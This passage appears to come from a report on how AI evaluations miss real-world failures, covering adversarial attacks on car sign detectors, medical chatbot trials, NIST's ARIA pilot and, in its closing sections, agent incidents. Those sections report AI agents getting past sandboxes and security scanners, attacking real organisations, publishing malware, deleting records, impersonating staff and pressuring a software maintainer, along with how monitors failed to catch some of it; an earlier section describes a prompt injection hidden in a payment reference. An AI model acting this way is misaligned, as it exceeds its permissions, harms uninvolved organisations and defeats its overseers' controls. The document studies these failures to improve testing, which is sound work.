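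The memory is probably not the only reason published attacks do badly on commercial cars. Researchers also often fit an attack too closely to the model they design it on. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-tested an older attack that succeeded 98.6% of the time on its original detector. It succeeded between 0.5% and 20% of the time on seven other detectors.

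Ma and colleagues also developed a newer attack that makes a car register a false sign. On a sunny afternoon, they drove two commercial cars from leading brands past the false sign ten times per scenario, and the attack worked in 97% of passes. At night, it fooled their own test detector in only 48% of frames, but they calculate that a system with memory would still register the sign every time.

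An attack counted as successful here if the sign appeared on the car's display. Ma and colleagues tested its effect on driving only in simulation, where the car made an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. The result is still a strong reason not to treat the older attacks' poor results as proof that commercial cars are safe. Those results were good evidence about the attacks available at the time, but a better attack existed about a year later.

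### Whether real attackers use these methods

All of these attackers were researchers, who are rewarded for success with a publication. Criminals want money and will usually take the easiest way to get it. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a team from universities and security companies, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples.

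They also examined a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, so the uncertainty came mostly from distribution shift. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

Attackers also normally face a whole system. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, which combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block mass attempts, including the repeated probing that many laboratory attacks rely on. The system responds after a delay, so a spammer may never learn which message triggered the response. Yet of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

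Researchers often count queries, the number of times an attacker sends the model an input, but this can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SoK* that researchers should consider an attack's running time when judging its success.

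This evidence is persuasive about ordinary crime, but it could miss the most effective attacks. The 9,000 pages were the ones the detector was unsure about. A highly effective adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never reach the people who review doubtful cases. The incident database likewise includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients but "we cannot prove it (yet)".

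*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in computer traffic. It argues that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients or easily query it, and that simple changes made blindly are the more practical threat. But attackers can work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker could make random changes and keep the ones that help. This is slower than using gradients, but it means that hiding them doesn't remove the weakness.

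Attackers are also likely to adapt once a system is worth attacking. If a bank blocks the old phishing tricks, they are no longer the easiest method. Apruzzese and colleagues would probably accept this, since they say that any attack succeeds given enough resources and that a defence only increases the resources needed. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The disagreement is over how soon more knowledgeable attackers will arrive, and an incident database can't settle that because it records only past attacks.

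### Language models and attackers who adapt

A public chatbot lacks much of the protection that an intrusion detector gets from being hidden. Anyone can send it a request, see at once whether it refuses, and try again with different words. Its defences therefore have to withstand people who have studied them.

Recent research suggests that a defence's scores against older attacks are a poor guide to how well it will withstand new ones. Talluri describes a study in which redesigning an attack raised its success rate against a defended language model from 2% to 50%. Someone who had seen only the 2% figure would have thought the defence nearly complete. The result covers a single model and is reported second-hand, so it can't show how much defences lose on average, but it matches the pattern in the earlier re-tests of image models.

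Adapting attacks is also becoming cheaper, because language models can do part of the work. One automated attacker that Talluri cites records what has worked before, and achieved 20% higher success rates at 46% lower cost. In a 2025 study of AI agents that try to break published defences, the agent that did best on simplified exercises succeeded on 75% of them but only 13% of real implementations. A stronger language model succeeded on 54% and 21%, so ranking the two by their exercise results would have given the wrong order for real implementations. Newer models may well do better on real implementations.

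### What a laboratory score supports

A high robustness score is evidence only that a particular model resists a particular kind of change under the attacks tried so far. It is weak evidence that a product is safe in use unless the testers knew how the defence worked, had time to redesign their attacks around it, and could make any change available to a real attacker.

A low robustness score is better evidence than a high one, because it shows that a weakness exists. Whether the weakness matters depends on the rest of the product, and a company that relies on those other parts should be able to name the one that blocks the attack and test it. "Criminals don't do this" is a reasonable argument for fixing easier problems first, but it needs regular review. It is also much stronger for a spam filter, where one successful attack does little harm, than for a car.

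The bank's assistant for suspicious activity reports is a case in between. A launderer who hides an instruction in a payment reference never sees the draft report, so he can't easily learn from a failed attempt. But if the bank built its assistant on a publicly available model, he can practise on that model. Ma and colleagues designed their false stop sign using one detector, and it worked on six others between 64% and 100% of the time. The bank's red teamers could reproduce the launderer's conditions by practising freely on the public model, then making a few attempts on the bank's own version without seeing the results.

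## Failures that appear when people use the system

Most users want the system to work, unlike a launderer who hides an instruction in a payment reference to make a bank's assistant fail. But they can still get bad results when they leave out an important fact, misread a correct answer, or trust the system when they shouldn't. Staff also have to fit a new tool into work they already do in their own way. A test that gives the model a complete question and marks its reply will miss all these problems.

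How much these failures matter depends on who the users are and how the product reaches them. Researchers have studied the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, with members of the public in Britain and with clinicians in Nairobi, and it was far more useful to the clinicians.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether chatbots based on large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about symptoms. The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

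Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

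The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

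The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole case | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that doctors call red flags.

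The level of care is the more important result, because it determines whether somebody with a dangerous headache goes to hospital. The chatbots made no detectable difference on that measure. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

The participants weren't ill, and they received £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to do so. The scenarios also covered only common conditions, so the results could differ for rare ones.

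### Where the correct answers were lost

Some of the loss occurred before the model had given any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

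Two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o in very similar terms, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Emergency care was correct, because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical sign of such a bleed, so there was some reason for the answers to differ, although Bean and colleagues present them as inconsistent. The more serious fault was that GPT-4o reassured the first participant without asking how the headache had started.

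The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two others, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Some participants noticed an error and steered the conversation back to a correct answer.

Participants also lost relevant conditions when they chose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so at most half of the participants who saw one included it in their answer. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so they could barely distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

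### Trusting a system too much or too little

Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should have followed. A simple formula shows how both affect the result:

joint accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the share of cases in which the model's advice is right, r is the chance that the person decides correctly when the advice is right, and k is the same chance when the advice is wrong. Under-reliance lowers r, and over-reliance lowers k.

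A more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot is right 80% of the time. Patients act correctly on 95% of its right answers and catch half of its wrong ones by reading the leaflet or phoning the pharmacist. They decide correctly in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of cases. The developer then switches to a model that is right 85% of the time and whose answers sound much more confident. Patients now act correctly on 97% of right answers but catch only 5% of wrong ones. They decide correctly in 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 83% of cases, although a test of the model alone would show an improvement.

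The Oxford trial showed signs of both problems. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, two seemed to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". People in the GPT-4o group were also more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although GPT-4o had not improved their decisions. Another participant held back information to test the chatbot's answers, which is a reasonable way to check a source but deprived the model of facts it needed.

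Medical training doesn't remove the difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, an LLM improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally, although it did better than the doctors when it worked alone. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would raise r but probably lower k. Doctors need a way to tell when the advice is wrong, such as a reason they can check against the patient.

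Testers should therefore measure r and k separately. The bank measures k by planting errors in draft reports. To measure r, it should also count how often investigators delete correct passages.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether a cheaper test would have predicted the result of their trial with 1,298 people. They gave the models 236 questions about the same medical conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for people, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly.

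The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

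The simulation hardly showed which scenarios would go badly for real users. If it had, it could have been useful even with results that were always too optimistic. When simulated patients' accuracy on the level of care was ten percentage points higher in one scenario than in another, real users' accuracy was only about two or three points higher, and even that estimate is very uncertain. For naming conditions, simulated patients' accuracy had no relationship to real users' accuracy.

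These findings come from a single simulator with a short prompt. A simulated patient that left out facts as often as real patients do might be a better predictor, but a developer would need conversations with real people to learn how often they leave facts out.

Participants used the three models, all from 2024, between August and October of that year. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Newer models may well ask better questions, which would address one of the main causes of failure. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots. The trial is stronger evidence that a high exam score and successful simulations do not guarantee that a chatbot will help its users, since participants with a chatbot did no better than those without one.

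### AI Consult in Nairobi

GPT-4o was more useful in a product that didn't depend on users to ask the right question. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the patient's electronic record during a visit and warns the clinician about possible mistakes, but the clinician makes every decision.

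*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Penda's tool, introduced in February 2024, which required clinicians to click a button to request feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and in many cases they ignored advice that was correct and practical.

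Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 to run in the background of every visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell is optional to read, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Much of the work went into deciding when to interrupt:

- Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back, so the check now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models so that advice would arrive in time. The controllers at Alicante had a similar complaint about late explanations.
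- In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of notes that the clinician was still writing, which produced another red alert, and so on. Engineers changed the trigger before the tool went into use.
- Early versions raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories. The criticisms were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked. Penda relaxed that threshold and kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

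These faults lay in the timing and frequency of the advice, so an exam for the model would have missed them.

The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and about half of the clinicians had AI Consult switched on. Independent doctors then rated the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32%.

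The effect grew after an initial period, once Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Penda had also been improving the tool during that period, so the effect of the encouragement is hard to separate from that of the better design. Korom and colleagues call the encouragement, the design and a capable model all crucial to success. That is plausible, and the low use of the first version supports it, but the study didn't vary the three separately. During the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Clinicians may have become better at their work, or simply learned what to write down before the check ran.

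The same doubt applies to the errors, because the doctors rated the clinicians' notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can reduce the number of apparent errors even if the care stays the same. Korom and several co-authors worked for Penda, and others worked for OpenAI, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. As with the simulated patients, replacing people with a model made the result look better. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the 13% that doctors found.

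### Whether the patients recovered

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it. The difference was not statistically significant.

A later randomized trial measured patient outcomes directly. A University of Birmingham team ran it, and *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reports that the trial again used GPT-4o, so it doesn't show what newer models would do. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, according to ReachMD, a medical education service.

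The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that was not significant. Hospitalizations and deaths were similar in the two groups. Reviewers who didn't know which group a record came from found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and no serious adverse event was linked to the tool.

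This is good evidence that AI Consult improved the records and the plans in them, and that it didn't cause a large increase in treatment failures. It is weaker evidence that patients didn't benefit. Assuming the two groups were the same size and patients' results were independent, the figures are compatible with anything from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to about 0.8 points more. The true range is wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The tool could therefore have prevented a fifth of treatment failures without the trial detecting it.

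Fourteen days is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer named Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may require surgery. One story can't show how often this happens, but a case like it might not count as a treatment failure within two weeks even if the clinician missed the defect.

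### NIST's ARIA pilot

The Oxford and Nairobi studies each used a single method to test people using a product. NIST's ARIA pilot put the same applications through fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing, which makes it possible to check whether the three methods' results agree. Amironesei and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications.

*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot's three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, the application must discuss a series without revealing later episodes, which stands in for protecting dangerous information. Meal Planner tests whether an application serves people with different needs equally well, and Pathfinder, a travel planner, tests whether it confidently makes things up.

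For Meal Planner, the fixed prompts asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for people including a vegetarian and somebody with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get recipes containing forbidden ingredients. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet or preferences and stopped when they had what they needed. Trained annotators judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

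NIST (2025) converted the answers to a risk scale from 0 to 10, on which higher is worse, and published three examples:

| Application and scenario | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application's overall score is the highest of its three scores. Application A did worst in red teaming, B with ordinary users and C on the fixed prompts. The fixed prompts alone would have made B look fairly safe and C look much riskier than its users found it. The scores can't show that C is worse than B, because the applications do different tasks.

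Even within a row, the three scores don't measure quite the same thing. The red teaming and field testing scores average the annotators' judgements with the testers' opinions, while the fixed-prompt score comes from annotators alone. Without the testers' opinions, B scores 3.75 in red teaming and 3.58 in field testing, so field testing with ordinary users is no longer its worst result. B's field score was high because testers found its answers unhelpful and incomplete. The typical tester strongly disagreed that B had revealed any spoilers, so B may have been withholding too much, which NIST also counts as a failure.

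In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest several explanations for C's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. The first explanation has some support, because annotators who read the field testers' conversations gave C a risk score of 3.56, while the testers gave it 2.03. The prompts also look odd. One asks whether a recipe shouldn't include cheese, which makes little sense unless the application has just provided a recipe.

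The pilot was too small to settle this. Greenberg and colleagues report 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and they warn that C's high scores on fixed prompts came from small samples. A problem that affects one user in twenty has a 38% chance of never appearing among 19 testers. In 111 of 741 judgements, the annotator couldn't decide whether the application had broken its rules. The scores also have no uncertainty estimates, which is another reason not to rank applications by them.

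The pilot is more useful as a design for others to copy. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, future rounds will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept, and ARIA is not a certification programme. A hospital that adopts the method would still have to recruit its own patients as field testers, because testers planning a barbecue can't show how a newly discharged patient will read an answer about medication.

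## Failures of the whole product and of agents with tools

A newly discharged patient who asks a chatbot about their tablets is using a finished product, while benchmark testers usually send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to a model and get text back. The product adds hidden instructions from its maker, web search, memory of earlier conversations, and filters on inputs and outputs, any of which can change the answer. The difference matters more when the product is an agent, because an agent can act on its mistakes.

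### One model, two routes

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured part of this difference for ChatGPT. They put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant, which was then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in. They took 198 questions from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven kinds of safety problem. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone, and the correct answer is that it can't be determined.

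The researchers asked each question through ChatGPT's website and through the API, with web search on and off, three times in each condition. This gave 4,812 responses, all from the same week.

| Benchmark and route | Correct, search off | Correct, search on | Questions with changing answers, search off | Questions with changing answers, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, API | 81.9% | 77.8% | 13.1% | 19.2% |
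| BBQ, website | 79.1% | 75.9% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, API | 88.5% | 80.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| SafetyBench, website | 85.9% | 84.4% | 12.3% | 8.4% |

With search off, the website was slightly less accurate on both benchmarks, though the difference on BBQ could be due to chance. On SafetyBench, its accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower (85.9% versus 88.5%). Encarnación and colleagues misread an odds ratio when they write that the website's SafetyBench responses were "roughly half as likely" to be correct.

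Search made more difference, lowering accuracy in every row. It reduced the API's accuracy on SafetyBench so much that the website scored higher. One plausible reason is that these questions contain everything needed to answer them, so web pages can only distract. Search would probably help with a question about a drug withdrawn last week. The audit gives testers good reason to use the search setting their users will have, but it is weak evidence about whether search makes a product safer.

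Some of the disagreement between the API and the website is random. On BBQ with search off, two API responses to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time, two website responses disagreed 10% of the time, and an API response and a website response disagreed 13% of the time. The difference between routes therefore accounts for only about three or four percentage points of the disagreement.

The two routes also cited very different sources, and with search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both routes' answers. A hospital that had checked the chatbot's sources through the API would know very little about the pages its patients were reading. But the researchers don't report how much the sources changed between repeated runs on one route, so randomness may explain part of this difference too. They also didn't check the quality of either set of sources.

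The finding on refusals is the weakest. The model declined to answer six times in 4,812 responses, across four questions, and never refused any of them more than twice in twelve runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if users can get past it by asking again. The principle is right, but these refusals didn't protect anyone from a dangerous answer. One of the questions asked who was on food stamps, and "not known" was among the options. A proper test would use requests that the product should refuse every time.

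The audit compared whole routes, so it can't show whether hidden instructions, filters or the search tool caused a given difference. The researchers stayed logged out, so they didn't test the effects of memory and personal settings, which might matter more than anything in the table.

Testers use the API mainly because it is much easier. The audit of the website needed automated browsers and delays between requests, and the company can change the product without announcing it. A bank that builds its own assistant, however, controls the instructions and filters, so it can run its 600 test cases through the finished assistant and repeat them after every change.

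### Why short tests miss agent failures

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how tools turn errors into actions, which it calls action amplification. Suppose the bank's assistant confuses the restaurant owner with his cousin. If the error is in a draft report, an investigator can delete it. If the assistant had permission to freeze accounts, it could freeze the cousin's account before anyone read the draft. The model's error rate would be the same, but each error would do more harm.

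Permissions are another difficulty. An agent receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, and Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many systems don't reliably tell the two apart. Even if no attacker has hidden instructions in the material, the agent can fail when two legitimate documents give conflicting instructions and nobody has told it which has priority.

Their remedy is to keep authorisation outside the model. The model proposes an action, and a separate program with fixed rules allows it, blocks it or asks a person, much as the safety shield did for the train. This should help with single actions, but it helps less when every step is permitted and the harm comes from the sequence.

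Long runs add to the risk. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, an agent would have a 2% chance of failing somewhere in a 20-step test and a 63% chance over 1,000 steps. The actual risk could be lower if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, or higher if it keeps trying after a refusal and learns from each attempt.

Some situations arise only in long runs. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received hours ago, or run out of permitted ways to do the task. It may also store a false statement in its memory and treat it as fact a week later. A short test that starts with an empty memory won't produce any of these situations, however often testers repeat it.

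Kasneci and Kasneci's perspective paper contains no new data or estimate of how common these failures are. In the summer of 2026, the developers provided evidence that some of them happen.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use by OpenAI's staff, the model behaved in ways that the company's deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI then paused access.

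In one case, staff gave the model a public benchmark and told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark came with instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox meant to contain it should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up at that point, but after about an hour this model found a weakness and published the result. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner while openly saying so.

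The setup relied on the model stopping at a restriction and returning to the user. Earlier models had done this, but a more persistent one did not. The approval system also treated a run as safe if each action in it looked acceptable.

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long runs. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. OpenAI reports, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. It did no damage only because it timed out, so "low severity" seems to understate the risk, even if it fairly describes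 the result.

OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but that finding covered only the redeployed model. The day after publishing this account, the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face during its cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses safeguard coverage in internal evaluations and difficult tasks that offered no safe exit. Protections for staff who use a model don't help much if the company runs its evaluations without them.

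### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments.

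The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew. The designers had also assumed that fictional targets could not be confused with real ones, but one invented company shared its name with a real website. Because everything within reach was supposed to be fictional, the prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

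The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
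- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic initially considered this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. It had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

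Anthropic's researchers also re-ran Mythos 5 from points within the incident, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames both the open connection and two faults in the models, which are biased reasoning, where a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company admits that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most of the re-runs.

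These models mistook the real internet for part of a test and behaved worse, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. A prompt that falsely described the environment probably made the models' mistake easier to make.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It then added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators now have to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor each run live. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do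 not have internet access" becomes false if somebody has left a connection open, while the instruction still applies.

Monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions in real time worked reliably. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

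### The test environment as a deployed system

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident after deliberately giving agents internet access. It did so to let them download tools, and assumed they would use the access for that. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

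AISI had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted this way when they had what they needed. AISI is now building finer network controls and live monitoring, and it requires evaluators to justify internet access each time.

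A test environment that contains a capable agent is also a deployed system, with suppliers, network connections and settings that somebody can get wrong. In the formula for the gap, harm during a test was almost always hypothetical. In Anthropic's evaluations the harm was real and affected organisations that had never agreed to take part, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the harm.

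A test environment therefore needs its own operational design domain and safety case, which should state the models, tools and connections it can safely contain. AISI's experience suggests that evaluators should review both whenever they add a more capable model. The same applies to the bank's test copy, which is supposed to send nothing outside the bank. Before each batch of tests, the bank could have the copy try to send a harmless message to an outside server that the bank controls, and check that the message doesn't arrive.

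AISI allowed internet access because isolation makes a test less realistic. Testing an agent offline can't show what a criminal could achieve with the same agent online. Evaluators can reduce the conflict between isolation and realism by allowing only the connections a task needs, but they probably can't remove it.

Faulty environments can also affect the models trained in them. Much agent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulated incidents, that model attacked outside systems and misbehaved more seriously than Anthropic's public models did. Another language model simulated the tools in these tests, so the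 result may not fully carry over to real tools, but it gives developers a second reason to repair their environments.

Incidents have continued since these changes. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's website and impersonated its staff during an outside company's alignment evaluation. The agents accessed no private data. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions agents that reached Australia's Medicare statistics service during training or evaluation.

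### What incident reports can establish

An incident shows that a failure can happen under particular conditions, but seldom how often it happens, because that requires counting the runs in which it could have happened and didn't.

Even when a report includes a count, the rate depends largely on which runs were chosen. Anthropic's first review found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%, but it covered a large collection of evaluations, few of which are likely to have combined an open internet connection with a reason to use it. AISI found 10 bad runs in a set of 122, or 8%, and all 122 had internet access. Anthropic also recreated the conditions of its incidents in a simulation that offered no solution within the rules, which made high rates likely. In that simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

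These figures don't show the rate for ordinary customers, because the models ran without the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI put on their public products. Anthropic calculates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

AISI's figures also vary by model. Of the 10 bad runs, nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. If the Mythos 5 runs were independent, the model's true rate of bad runs in this setup would probably lie between about 10% and 35%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

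Reports also depend on disclosure. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures included a full root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version, so outsiders could seldom check whether a later model had the same fault. Manifold Security, which compiled the list, sells AI security and benefits if the problem looks serious. But the list, like the database of attacks on machine learning, omits incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

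A company with many reported incidents may have searched harder than its competitors. Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking for them. The cluster of reports in the summer of 2026 could be due to more searching as well as more failures.

Companies that describe their own incidents also have an interest in how the account makes them look. Irregular gave its account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Zack Korman, who runs an AI company focused on cybersecurity, told The Record that the account was "full of excuses".

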